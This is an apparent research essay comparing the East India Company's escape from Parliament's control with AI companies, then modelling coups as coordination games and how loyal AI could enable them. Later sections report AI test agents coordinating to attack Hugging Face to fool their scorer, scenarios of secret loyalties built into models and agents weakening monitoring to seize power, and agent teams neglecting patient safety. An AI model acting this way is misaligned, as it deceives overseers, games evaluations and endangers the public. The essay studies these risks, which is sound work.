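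The study leaves out attempts that failed or that leaders rejected, so we cannot use it to estimate an adventurer's chance of success. It is still good evidence that faster communication helps principals keep control, but faster communication doesn't guarantee control. Ten of the unauthorized gains happened in places that had the telegraph. Japanese officers seized Manchuria in 1931 and 1932, when Tokyo could contact them quickly but could not make them obey.

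### How Parliament took control

The Company's share price rose in 1766 on news that it had gained the right to tax Bengal. The next year the government made the Company agree to pay it £400,000 a year, which gave the state responsible for restraining the Company a direct interest in its conquest. Many politicians also had a personal interest. Dalrymple estimates that about 40% of members of Parliament held Company shares. His figure of around one member in 20 sitting on the Company's board is too high for any one time, because the House of Commons had 558 members and the board had only 24 seats.

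Money as well as distance therefore explains why London didn't restrain the Company in Bengal. London had no chance to stop Clive in 1757, but it had years to reject the results and chose to share in them. Faster ships would have brought the directors' objections to Bengal sooner, but London would have wanted the revenue just as much.

Crises eventually forced Parliament to do more. Dalrymple estimates that a famine in 1769 and 1770 killed perhaps a fifth of Bengal's people, and he holds the Company's negligence partly responsible. In June 1772 Alexander Fordyce, a banker who had speculated in Company shares, fled from debts of £550,000. His bank failed, panic spread across Britain and into Europe, and by autumn the Company was asking the government to rescue it.

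In 1773 Parliament lent the Company £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act. The Act created a governor-general and council in Calcutta, set up a royal court there, and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence from India. This gave the government better information, but ministers still received it as late as the directors did.

Pitt's India Act of 1784 went further. It put a government board over the Company's directors and declared that schemes of conquest in India were repugnant to the nation's wish, honour and policy. It also barred the governor-general from starting a war without permission from London unless an enemy had attacked or was preparing to attack. An official who wanted a war could usually find such a threat, and the Company's largest conquests came after the Act. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, defeated Mysore and took large territories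 from the Marathas before London recalled him.

Parliament also impeached Warren Hastings, a former governor-general. His trial began in 1788, and the Lords acquitted him seven years later. According to Goedecke's notes on Dalrymple's book, the prosecution was right about the Company's cruelty in general but wrong about most of the specific facts. Parliament was still badly informed decades after Plassey, even though the relevant officials were back in London and could answer questions.

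Communication improved. By 1854 mail from Southampton to Bombay through Egypt took 28 days, according to *The Post Office of India and Its Story*. The British used telegraph lines within India to suppress the uprising of 1857, then hurried to lay cables from England (Headrick 2010, *A Double-Edged Sword*). Chapman dates India's first telegraph link with Britain to 1864, while Anderson uses 1870 as the date for an operating line.

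The uprising began among the Company's own Indian soldiers. Welsch argues that the Company's government at times came close to being a stratocracy, a state ruled by its army. Parliament had trouble controlling the directors, the directors had trouble controlling their officials in India, and the officials lost control of the soldiers on whom they all depended. In 1858, 93 years after the grant of taxes, Parliament transferred the Company's territory and army to the Crown. No telegraph yet linked the two countries, but the state was able to take over once it had the political will, which it found after a war had killed hundreds of thousands of people.

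### What an AI company has in common with the Company

Stanger and Dalrymple both use this history to warn about technology firms. Stanger argues that private firms are again taking over public functions, but in months instead of centuries. Stanger also says the Company changed from trader to ruler so gradually that few people at the time noticed. That fits the Company's early growth better than its capture of Bengal, which took nine years and several battles. After 1766, people in London did notice, and they argued about it for decades. An AI company could likewise gain dangerous power in full view of people who were profiting from it.

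Dalrymple concludes that "States can master corporations", but may wait until terrible damage is done. He compares the market value of companies such as Nvidia, which makes AI chips, with the yearly output of countries. This comparison makes the companies look stronger than they are, because market value reflects the profits investors expect over many years, and a company cannot spend it like tax revenue. An AI company's income, access to force and distance from its regulator are better evidence of whether it could follow the East India Company's path.

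Leading AI companies have large incomes and can raise money from investors, but customers and investors pay voluntarily, while the Company could send soldiers to collect taxes in Bengal. An AI company that frightened its customers, lenders or government might lose its income when it most needed the money. The Company's revenue became more secure as it gained power, because taxpayers had fewer rivals to turn to.

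AI companies do not have armies, but some have influence over other people's. Dalrymple describes how SpaceX's Starlink satellites became essential to Ukraine's communications, and how Elon Musk refused in 2022 to enable coverage near Crimea, reportedly stopping a Ukrainian naval drone operation. A supplier that can switch off an army's equipment has some power over how that army fights, but it can't order the soldiers to fight for it, as the Company could with its own troops.

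The comparison seems weakest on distance, since a regulator can phone an AI company or send police to its offices, and its data centres are often in the same country as the government. But the East India Company's headquarters, which had as few as 35 staff for much of the eighteenth century, were also within Parliament's reach, and Parliament still could not see or quickly control what was happening in Bengal. An AI company's most advanced systems might be just as hard to supervise if it uses them only internally and officials do not understand them.

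Ajeya Cotra, writing for Planned Obsolescence, describes how such a gap could become dangerous. The leading AI companies have been within a few months of each other, but if AI greatly speeds up AI research, the company in front could turn that lead into systems vastly more powerful than anyone else's. The government might then have to buy that company's AI to defend itself against threats involving the same AI. Or the company could keep its AI to itself and use it to design weapons.

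Awadh's history shows how the first possibility can work, though Cotra does not discuss the East India Company. After losing at Buxar, Awadh relied on the Company for defence. Roy estimates that Awadh's payments for that protection equalled about 74% of its revenue between the mid-1780s and early 1790s. This left it unable to pay for an adequate army of its own, and treaties limited what it could do. The Company had helped cause Awadh's financial weakness, and its officials later used the ruler's weakness as an argument for taking over. The Company annexed Awadh in 1856.

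A government that depended on one AI company for defence could similarly lose its independence without a battle. It would start with more protection than Awadh had, including courts, tax revenue and an army that does not belong to the company, and it would probably want a second supplier. This protection would weaken if the leading company's AI became so much better that a competitor's product was useless against it, which is the situation Cotra fears. To develop decisive weapons itself, the company would also have to overcome the production delays that slow everyone else.

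### How quickly governments learn and act

Modern governments can respond within days when they know what they want to stop. In October 2020 Jack Ma, a co-founder of Alibaba, criticized financial regulators. Within days Chinese authorities halted the share sale of his financial company, Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT launched, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI restored ChatGPT there the next month after making changes.

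The American government has also shown that it can put pressure on an AI company. In the winter of 2025–26 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use the company's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Dalrymple points out that Parliament intervened in 1773 to restrain a company's violence, while the Trump administration was trying to remove a company's own restraints. People who doubt how the state would use its power over AI companies can take little comfort from this case.

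General rules take longer. Stanger contrasts overnight software updates with congressional hearings, which can take months or years. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared in between, so lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. Taiwan moved faster on a narrower problem. As Stanger describes in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026), its government consulted 447 randomly recruited citizens about deepfake investment scams in 2024 and put many of their concerns into law within months.

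In 2026 the American response to the most capable AI models was quicker than most legislation but limited in scope. In April Anthropic withheld its most capable model from general release and offered it to about 50 vetted partners. On 2 June Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary system in which companies let officials examine certain models for up to 30 days before release. The National Security Agency chooses which models the system covers. Officials privately sent the detailed framework to a few companies in early August. Stanger objects that the rules are secret and that the public has no say in them.

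Thirty days may be long enough to test a model before its public release, but a review of that length does less to reveal what a company is doing with models it doesn't plan to release. If AI made a company's research ten times faster, the company would make 300 days' progress, at the old pace, during a 30-day review, and more than three years' progress in the four months between April and August. Officials would need to know about the system while the company was developing it, and to have decided beforehand what would make them intervene.

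Clive's freedom to act depended partly on how long messages took to arrive, a delay that modern communications have almost eliminated. An AI company's employees can warn the government within minutes, which nobody in Calcutta could do. But they have to notice the danger and be willing to report it, and the official they reach has to believe them and understand why it matters. If the AI is hiding what it is doing, even the company's managers may not know there is anything to report.

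Cotra proposes two rules for the leading company, with an outside party to check that it follows them. It would have to sell any model it uses internally and train its AI to obey the law instead of the company. The first rule would help officials and rivals see what the company has, much as the Regulating Act made the directors share their letters. But that rule would also have stopped Anthropic from limiting its model to about 50 partners, which Stanger thinks may have been the responsible choice. Giving government examiners access to every model in internal use would provide much of the same information without requiring the company to sell dangerous abilities.

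The second rule deals with a problem that Pitt saw in 1759. Walsh reported that Pitt did not think the Company should have Bengal's revenue, but worried that giving it to the Crown would endanger British liberties. A government that took control of a company's superhuman AI might likewise give its own leader too much power, and Torges thinks heads of government account for most of the risk that a small group will take over. An AI that reliably obeyed the law would not help a chief executive or a president seize power illegally. Someone would still have to check that the company had not secretly trained it to make an exception.

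## Coordination: why coups succeed or collapse within hours

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by people inside the state to remove its sitting executive. A leader who wants to seize power illegally usually needs soldiers to help, and soldiers can refuse, stall or wait to see who is winning. Plotters usually start with only a small part of the army on their side, and how the rest responds often determines the outcome before the next morning.

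### Guessing what the others will do

In *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* (1968), the strategist Edward Luttwak treated a coup much like a small military operation. According to Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), he stressed secrecy, speed, intelligence and tactical skill, and assumed that the more competent side would probably win. Other writers see a coup as a kind of violent election, won by whichever side has more support among the people who matter.

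The political scientist Naunihal Singh rejected both views in *Seizing Power* (2014). He interviewed officers who had lived through coups in Ghana, and most said their politics had little to do with which side they took. They wanted to be on the winning side and to avoid losing their soldiers in a hopeless fight.

Singh concluded that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person does best by doing what the others do. Beth Rabinowitz explains in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* that his version is an old puzzle about a couple who prefer different entertainments but would rather spend the evening together than apart. Officers may likewise prefer different governments, but most would accept either one to avoid fighting their colleagues. This helps explain why coups rarely kill many people and why the losers usually surrender or flee.

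In Luttwak's account, speed matters because it keeps the government from organizing a defence. If Singh is right, it also leaves officers no time to doubt that the coup will win.

We can write an officer's choice as a bet. Let *p* be the chance he gives the coup of succeeding. Compared with staying out, he gains G if he joins and it succeeds, and loses L if he joins and it fails. On average, joining is worth *p*G − (1 − *p*)L. This is more than zero when:

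*p* > L / (G + L)

Suppose an officer values a promotion if the coup succeeds at 1 and prison if it fails at −3. He joins only if he thinks the coup has more than a 75% chance of success. If he values prison at −9, that threshold rises to 90%.

Plotters can lower this threshold by threatening to punish everyone who stays out. Joining then also saves the officer from a purge, so G is larger. Raising G from 1 to 3 in the first example lowers the threshold from 75% to 50%. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) argues that such threats help only up to a point, because officers will not want to join a junta they fear too much.

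The officer's estimate of *p* depends mostly on what he expects other officers to do. Suppose there are ten army units near a capital, and each commander takes the chance of success to be the share of units that join. With a threshold of 75%, all the commanders join if they expect eight units in total to take part, and none join if they expect seven. The same commanders, with the same weapons and grievances, can therefore win quickly or never act, depending on what they expect of each other.

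Real commanders differ in how much risk they will take. Suppose there are ten commanders with one unit each. The first joins a coup whatever happens, the second joins once 10% of the units have joined, the third waits for 20%, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for 90%. Each commander who joins brings in the next, until all ten have joined. But if the third commander waits for 30% instead, the coup stops at two units, even though the other nine commanders are as willing as before.

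### Why plotters seize broadcasters

Plotters often try to capture a radio station early, even though it has little military value, because a broadcast reaches every commander at once and each knows that the others are hearing it too. Game theorists call this common knowledge. An officer who learns from a private phone call that the coup is winning still doesn't know what the others have been told. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes that Singh drew on earlier work on common knowledge by Michael Chwe.

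Singh argued that plotters should use the broadcast to announce that they have already won and that nearly the whole army is with them, and not waste time explaining why the government deserved to fall. If enough officers believe the announcement, it comes true. Singh thought Hugo Chávez's 1992 attempt to overthrow Venezuela's government failed, despite its wide support, because the plotters garbled their message.

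Turkey's attempted coup in July 2016 is a difficult case for this advice. Soldiers took over the state broadcaster and announced they were in charge. But they had failed to kill or capture President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who spoke to the country through an aide's iPhone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties condemned the coup. Orbach concludes that plotters in a modern country can't silence everyone else, so they have to persuade people while their opponents can still speak. He also thinks Singh was too quick to dismiss street protests.

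Orbach makes a similar complaint about ideology. In February 1936, junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo, and some undecided officers seemed ready to join them. Then the emperor ordered the army to put down the rising. Once his wishes were clear, no senior officer could keep supporting the rebels. This is good evidence that beliefs matter, though they may have worked partly as Singh described. Each officer knew that the others revered the emperor, so he could predict from the order what they would do.

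### How often coups succeed

About half of all coup attempts succeed. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) compares its count with several others, including Marshall and Marshall's. The *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois's Cline Center uses a broader definition and has data up to early 2026.

| Dataset | Period | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
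|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2017 | 475 | 235 | 49% |
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 | 51% |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48% |
| Marshall and Marshall | 1950–2017 | 530 | 210 | 40% |
| Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 472 | 54% |

Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, while Albrecht and colleagues require ten. The Cline Center lists 281 conspiracies that never became open attempts. Counting those as failures would lower the success rate in its data to 41%.

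Powell and Thyne still update their list, and have tentatively added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026. They expect to make substantial revisions soon, but recent attempts alone can't have changed the success rate much. Even 30 more attempts since 2017 would have raised it only to 52% if all had succeeded, or lowered it to 47% if all had failed.

A coup's chance of success depends heavily on the rank of its leaders. Singh found that attempts led by generals succeeded roughly two thirds of the time, compared with less than half for colonels and majors and less than a third for captains and enlisted soldiers. A captain has to use force to get people's attention, but a general can call a meeting, telephone other commanders and give orders through the usual channels, so the coup can look finished before anyone has to choose a side.

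Formal rank is only part of this, however. Albrecht and colleagues classify plotters by whether they already belong to the political elite, and they too find that coups by members of that elite are much more likely to succeed. Although Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel both times, they count him as an outsider when he helped overthrow Egypt's king in 1952 and as an insider when he pushed aside General Naguib two years later.

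Capozza argues that plotters wait until their chances are just good enough to justify the risk of hanging, so the success rate mainly reflects how much risk they will accept. These rates therefore don't measure how likely a randomly chosen plot would be to succeed. In the formula above, a threshold of 50% would mean that plotters value winning about as much as they fear losing. If AI made coups easier, plotters might attempt more of them at the same odds, so the success rate could stay near 50% while the number of successful coups rose.

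### Madrid, 1981

At 6:23 p.m. on 23 February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero led about 200 Civil Guards into the Spanish parliament, fired into the ceiling and took the deputies and the cabinet hostage. In Valencia, General Jaime Milans del Bosch put tanks on the streets. The plotters expected an armoured division near Madrid to occupy the capital and other regional commanders to join the coup.

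The plotters had told officers that King Juan Carlos supported the coup and that General Alfonso Armada would be with him at the palace. The division's commander, José Juste, telephoned the palace and asked for Armada. The king's secretary replied that Armada was not there and was not expected. Juste now had reason to doubt the rest of what he had heard, and he began calling back his units. Soldiers had already occupied the state broadcaster, but they left later that evening.

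The king spent hours telephoning the regional commanders, several of whom hesitated. The plotters had begun without agreeing on what they wanted. Around midnight Armada went to parliament and proposed a coalition government with himself at its head, but Tejero rejected it because it would have included socialists and communists.

At 1:14 a.m. Spanish television broadcast the king, in military uniform, ordering the army to uphold the constitution. Milans withdrew his tanks before dawn, and Tejero surrendered around noon. Tejero's men had held almost the entire government for more than 17 hours, but the coup failed because the rest of the army did not join it.

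### Moscow, 1991

The plotters in Moscow had much more power. They included the Soviet vice-president, the defence minister and the head of the KGB. On 18 August 1991 they isolated President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea. At 6 a.m. the next day, state radio and television announced that he was ill and that an emergency committee had taken charge. Tanks entered the city that morning.

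The committee did not arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, and he reached the Russian parliament that morning. At about 1 p.m. he climbed onto a tank outside and called for a general strike. Some tank crews went over to his side. At a press conference that afternoon, the vice-president's hands shook on camera. The evening news showed Yeltsin on the tank.

The committee planned to storm the parliament in the early hours of 21 August, but officers in the KGB's special forces were unwilling to attack a building surrounded by civilians. Singh argued that the plotters still had far more force than Yeltsin. According to Orbach's account of Singh's argument, Yeltsin's side spread the word that officers were deserting the committee in large numbers. The committee's members became almost certain that their troops would disobey, and they cancelled the assault at the last moment.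 The defence minister ordered the army out of Moscow later that morning, about 50 hours after the first broadcast.

Coups led from the top usually succeed, so Rabinowitz treats the failure of the 1991 Moscow coup as a puzzle and finds Singh's explanation compelling. The committee had the broadcasters and the tanks but did not use them, and officers had two days to notice.

### Seoul, 2024

On 3 December 2024, at about 10:27 p.m., President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television. A military decree then banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's. But under the constitution, the Assembly could end martial law by a majority vote, so Yoon's opponents needed 151 of its 300 members to reach the chamber before soldiers could stop them.

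Special forces were to fly in by helicopter, but the command controlling Seoul's airspace delayed their clearance for about 40 minutes. The troops landed around 11:50 p.m. By then many lawmakers had got past the police, some by climbing the fence, and people were watching live on their phones. Soldiers broke in through the windows soon after 12:30 a.m. and met staff who had piled furniture against the doors.

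The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to have the lawmakers dragged out. Yoon denied this, and the soldiers did not remove them. A colonel from another command testified that he had received a similar order and had told reinforcements to stop before crossing the bridge to the Assembly. At about 1 a.m., all 190 members present voted to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it at around 4:30, six hours after declaring it.

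When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup excludes Yoon's attempt because it was a self-coup, an illegal seizure of further power by a leader already in office. But Yoon faced the same obstacle as other coup leaders. He lawfully commanded everyone he sent, yet a 40-minute delay and a few reluctant officers may have been enough to defeat him.

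### Machines that do not weigh the odds

In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power by using AI in place of human supporters. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove the need to win over soldiers. A machine built to obey one person does not weigh the chance of promotion against the risk of prison, or wait to see what other units do. They are considering AI that is better than top human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers.

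"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three risk factors. One is that leaders could openly make an AI workforce loyal to themselves. For example, a head of state could insist that military systems obey the commander-in-chief, and the designers might never decide what a system should do when an order is illegal.

The head of an AI company could also tell its AI systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation could then pass the loyalty on, until an army bought robots that would turn on it when told to. The plan would need very few people, so few could expose it.

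The last is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might control AI far more capable than anyone else's, and could use it to hack an army's machines, build a private force or plan a more conventional coup.

Some of these plans could work only once robots and drones were in service, and armed forces may be slow to hand over control. But Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening, so a partly automated army might be enough.

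The example of the ten commanders supports this. The coup stalled at two units because one man waited for 30% of the others to join. Suppose the government replaces the most cautious unit, which was waiting for 90%, with machines that obey the plotters. The coup now starts with two units, and the commander waiting for 10% makes three. That is enough for the two men waiting for 30%, and then the rest follow. Automating one unit in ten therefore turns the failed coup into a successful one, because the remaining officers know the machines will not back out.

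The same arithmetic can help a government. Suppose machines that refuse illegal orders replace the unit that was waiting for 10% to join in the version where all ten commanders joined. The coup then stops at one unit. This effect depends on whom the machines obey and whether everyone knows whom they obey.

Loyal machines would have been more likely to reverse the failure in Seoul than those in Moscow or Madrid. Without the 40-minute delay, the helicopters would have landed in Seoul soon after 11 p.m., when far fewer lawmakers had arrived, and machines would have dragged out those who had. In Moscow, machines would have stormed the parliament if ordered to, but the committee would still have had to give the order. The plotters in Madrid already had 200 men who obeyed them all night, so more obedience from those men would not have helped, though an obedient armoured division might have.

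AI could also affect what human officers believe. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of an army relies on the same AI system for advice. Plotters hack it and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This message could be more convincing than one from a captured radio station, since officers would be used to trusting the system. It would work less well if the officers could still telephone each other, as Juste telephoned the palace.

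Forethought's proposed safeguards would mostly make plotters need supporters again. Armies could send orders through several officers, require more than one person to approve large operations, buy AI from independent suppliers, and train it to refuse illegal commands. But an AI trained to refuse illegal orders might also refuse a lawful one during a war. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar acknowledge that people may be reluctant to trust AI to judge which orders are lawful.

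### Do many copies act as one?

One objection to the argument so far is that it treats a thousand machines as one agent, when copies of an AI are separate agents. Copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers set during training, but each receives its own instructions and sees only its own part of the situation. A copy guarding a bridge may not know what a copy at the parliament is doing, or whether they have both received the same orders.

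How much the coordination problem matters depends on who is attempting the takeover. People who use AI can give every copy the same order. Misaligned AI systems acting for themselves would have to find each other, agree on a plan and keep it hidden. Their one advantage over human plotters would be that a copy can guess what the others will do by considering what it would do in their place, though this guess is reliable only if the others have seen similar inputs.

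The clearest evidence that copies can organize themselves comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack.

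The agents were trying to pass a test. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they hoped to learn how OpenAI was scoring them so they could fool the scorer. They recognized that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their assignment, but they joined because they thought it would be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

The attack grew much like a successful coup. METR looked at 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours beforehand. About 20% of them were taking part before one agent showed that the attack could work, and participation then quickly rose above 90%. A few agents coordinated the others and assigned jobs. Some risked failing their own tests to get information for the rest.

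But most of these agents had little to lose. An agent that expects to fail its test has an L close to zero, so the formula gives it a threshold close to zero too. Recruiters among the agents looked for others in that position, and told one that its score was already worthless while its help could save hundreds. This shows that AI agents can coordinate quickly on a shared aim when they risk little by joining. It is weaker evidence about what they would do if people would permanently shut them down for failing.

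The agents did not all act together either. Only a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched were in contact, and METR found that their coordination sometimes broke down into conflicts. Commenters on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, pointed to one agent that recognized the activity as malicious and stayed out. The passage they quoted does not show it warning anyone. The commenters also criticized the inquiry's narrow scope and OpenAI's power to redact the findings, though METR said that no undisclosed redaction was important to its conclusions.

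An experiment published that November found that AI teams coordinated badly. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job either to one AI agent or to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the result showed how much weight the agents gave to safety.

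Teams of agents generally did worse than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a task about recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

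Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the safety gap between teams and single agents in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it, and these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. The explanation fit the news task less well. A group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone.

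The two findings are compatible. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were all trying to beat the same scorer, so each had a reason to cooperate. In the hospital task, patient safety concerned every agent, but none was specifically assigned to it. Copies of an AI may therefore coordinate well on a goal that each is pursuing, but neglect one that nobody has assigned.

This would not necessarily protect against a coup. A plotter could divide the work so that one agent plans routes, another schedules flights and a third cuts telephone lines. An agent that would refuse to help if it saw the whole plan might do its own part and assume someone else had checked the rest. In Seoul, the colonel who stopped the reinforcements understood what they were going to do, but an AI in the same position might need an explicit instruction to ask.

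Copies of a model are also more likely than soldiers to all obey or all refuse. Suppose that a coup needs 20 units and that each has a 10% chance of refusing. If the units decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is about 12%. If all 20 run on the same model and react to the order in the same way, the chance is 90%. That greatly helps the plotter but adds a new risk, since in the other 10% of cases every unit refuses and nobody is left to carry on. Using several independently trained models would restore some of the disagreement that makes human armies unreliable for coups, provided that a single company's AI had not designed them all.

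## Slow institutions: would armed forces hand over control?

Loyal machines can help a coup only if an army has already armed them or replaced soldiers with them. In August 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, described how armed forces might do this for an AI that nobody had ordered to seize power. AI agents would first set up a hidden operation inside the company that made them, recruit newer models and weaken the company's tools for monitoring them. As the company handed over more of its work, the agents would come to run the company and develop its later systems. By then governments and armed forces might depend fully on those systems, so the agents could seize hard power. Cotra thought AI would probably be capable of the first step within six months but gave no date for the last.

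Cotra has separately explained why armed forces would become so dependent. AI can already find flaws in important software so quickly that developers need AI to repair them in time. If drones could hunt down anyone anywhere, police might need drones of their own to prevent murders. Armies would face the same pressure from other countries' AI. Each new use could look like a reasonable defence to the officials approving it.

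Steckler replied in October that the step from computers to armed force is much harder than such stories suggest. Comparing the two positions requires distinguishing three conditions. An army buys an AI system when it pays for the system and puts it into service. It depends on the system if it would fight much worse without it. It cannot take control back if it can no longer switch the system off, or could not defend itself after doing so. Cotra's route requires armed forces to be unable to take control back, but most of the evidence is about how quickly they buy things.

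### Steckler's reply

Steckler describes three ways an AI could gain hard power. It could take over existing weapons, most likely drones and other systems the armed forces had already handed to AI. It could make its own weapons in factories it had built, captured or persuaded people to run. Or it could get armed forces not to fight. It could do this by threatening or cajoling leaders into ordering them to stand down, or by controlling something so dangerous, such as the nuclear arsenal, that resistance seemed too risky.

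His evidence is strongest against the first. The United States has more than 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad, with thousands of aircraft and tanks and hundreds of warships. People generally guard this equipment, operate it and keep it off the internet. Even "AI-enabled" drones mostly have human pilots, and their AI is built for particular tasks, unlike general models such as Claude. Somebody has to switch on a small drone before it can fly, and crews load larger ones onto catapults. An AI could therefore take over the arsenal only if the armed forces first replaced much of it with machines that are still theoretical. Steckler thinks they are unlikely to do this, and that the change would give people time to become more alert to the danger.

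He argues that poorly controlled military AI systems already threaten large-scale harm short of a takeover, and that officials who would dismiss takeover stories might act on those nearer risks. Many precautions would help with both kinds of risk.

Guarded equipment is a weaker argument against the third way. Offline helicopters would be of little use if an AI frightened or deceived a president into grounding them, though crews might ignore the order, as soldiers have during coups. Even an offline helicopter may depend on online systems to order its fuel and spare parts.

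### Horses, floppy disks and the A-10

Steckler gives three examples of how slowly the American armed forces change. The first, which is correct, is that some cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s. American cavalrymen made their last mounted charge in the Philippines in January 1942, more than twenty years after the First World War had shown how vulnerable horses were to machine guns. But the charge scattered the Japanese infantry in its path, and by then American factories were producing tanks in large numbers.

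The second example is a US nuclear command system that used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. It ran on a 1970s IBM computer and helped coordinate bombers and missiles, according to *Information Technology*, a 2016 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Pentagon then planned to replace the disks by 2017 (The Hill, *US nuclear emergency messaging system still uses floppy disks*), but did not do so until June 2019 (Insinna, *The US nuclear forces’ Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system*). The officer in charge did not seem embarrassed by the system's age, saying "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address" (The Washington Times, 2019).

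The third is the A-10, a slow, heavily armed aircraft that attacks ground forces close to friendly troops. GAO's *Status of the Air Force's Efforts to Replace the A-10 Aircraft* (1988) confirms Steckler's statement that in 1986 the Air Force recommended replacing it. However, the fleet was not old, as the last A-10 had arrived only in March 1984. The Air Force wanted to start replacing the aircraft in 1993, before they wore out, because it doubted that they would survive Soviet air defences. It proposed a modified F-16, but the Defense Secretary's office was concerned that the Air Force had not considered every alternative and ordered another study. By 1989 the Air Force had spent about $27 million evaluating 28 aircraft without satisfying the doubters, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What’s Bogging Down the AirLand Fighter?* (1989).

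The Soviet Union then collapsed, which removed the main reason for hurrying. The Air Force has tried to retire the A-10 for more than a decade, but Congress has repeatedly stopped it, and the aircraft performed unexpectedly well in the 2026 war with Iran, according to *Ustawa jak odgłos działka. Słynne amerykańskie samoloty jednak nie zostaną uziemione?* in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita (2026). Retirement is now due in 2030 (Scanlon, *House panel backs A-10 Warthog through 2030, eyes autonomous successors*, 2026). In July 2026 the Air Force still had not identified a replacement (Scanlon, *The BRRRRT Act would keep more Warthogs flying*, 2026). The delay therefore had several causes, including a good argument for keeping the aircraft.

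All three examples show how slowly armed forces retire old equipment, not how slowly they adopt new equipment. The Air Force kept buying newer fighters during the decades it flew the A-10. The examples are therefore weak evidence about how fast an army will buy AI. They are better evidence that an army could take control back from AI, because if it had to switch off its new equipment, it could still fight with the old.

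### How quickly the Pentagon buys AI

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, provides better evidence on buying. It draws on interviews with officials, manufacturers and people with experience of the war in Ukraine. Steckler also wrote the October essay, so the study adds detail to it but is not independent support.

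The study sorts the obstacles into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. Several of them contributed to the failure of Replicator, a programme that the Biden administration launched in 2023 to deliver several thousand autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblade drones, which cost about $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed bureaucracy. The programme had no budget of its own, so the services made it use their existing contracts. A committee chose the aircraft, and then separate offices managed the Switchblade and its munition.

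Testing can also take longer than building. The Navy ordered an unmanned helicopter called the Fire Scout in 2012 and flew it the next year, but did not clear it for operations until 2019. In 2024 the Navy decided to get rid of it.

Other researchers agree that organizations are a large part of the problem. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, argues that America's difficulty in adapting to military AI is institutional, not technological. Sweeney (2025), in *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, found that popular visions of a superintelligence directing drone swarms did not match what the Air Force had, though that finding is now 18 months old.

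Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more general case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish three steps: inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting those products widely used. They argue that the last step takes longest because organizations have to change how they work. Factory owners, for example, took about 40 years to gain much from electric motors because they had to redesign their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. War seems to qualify, but they left military AI out of their analysis. An army that delays may also lose to one that adopts AI sooner.

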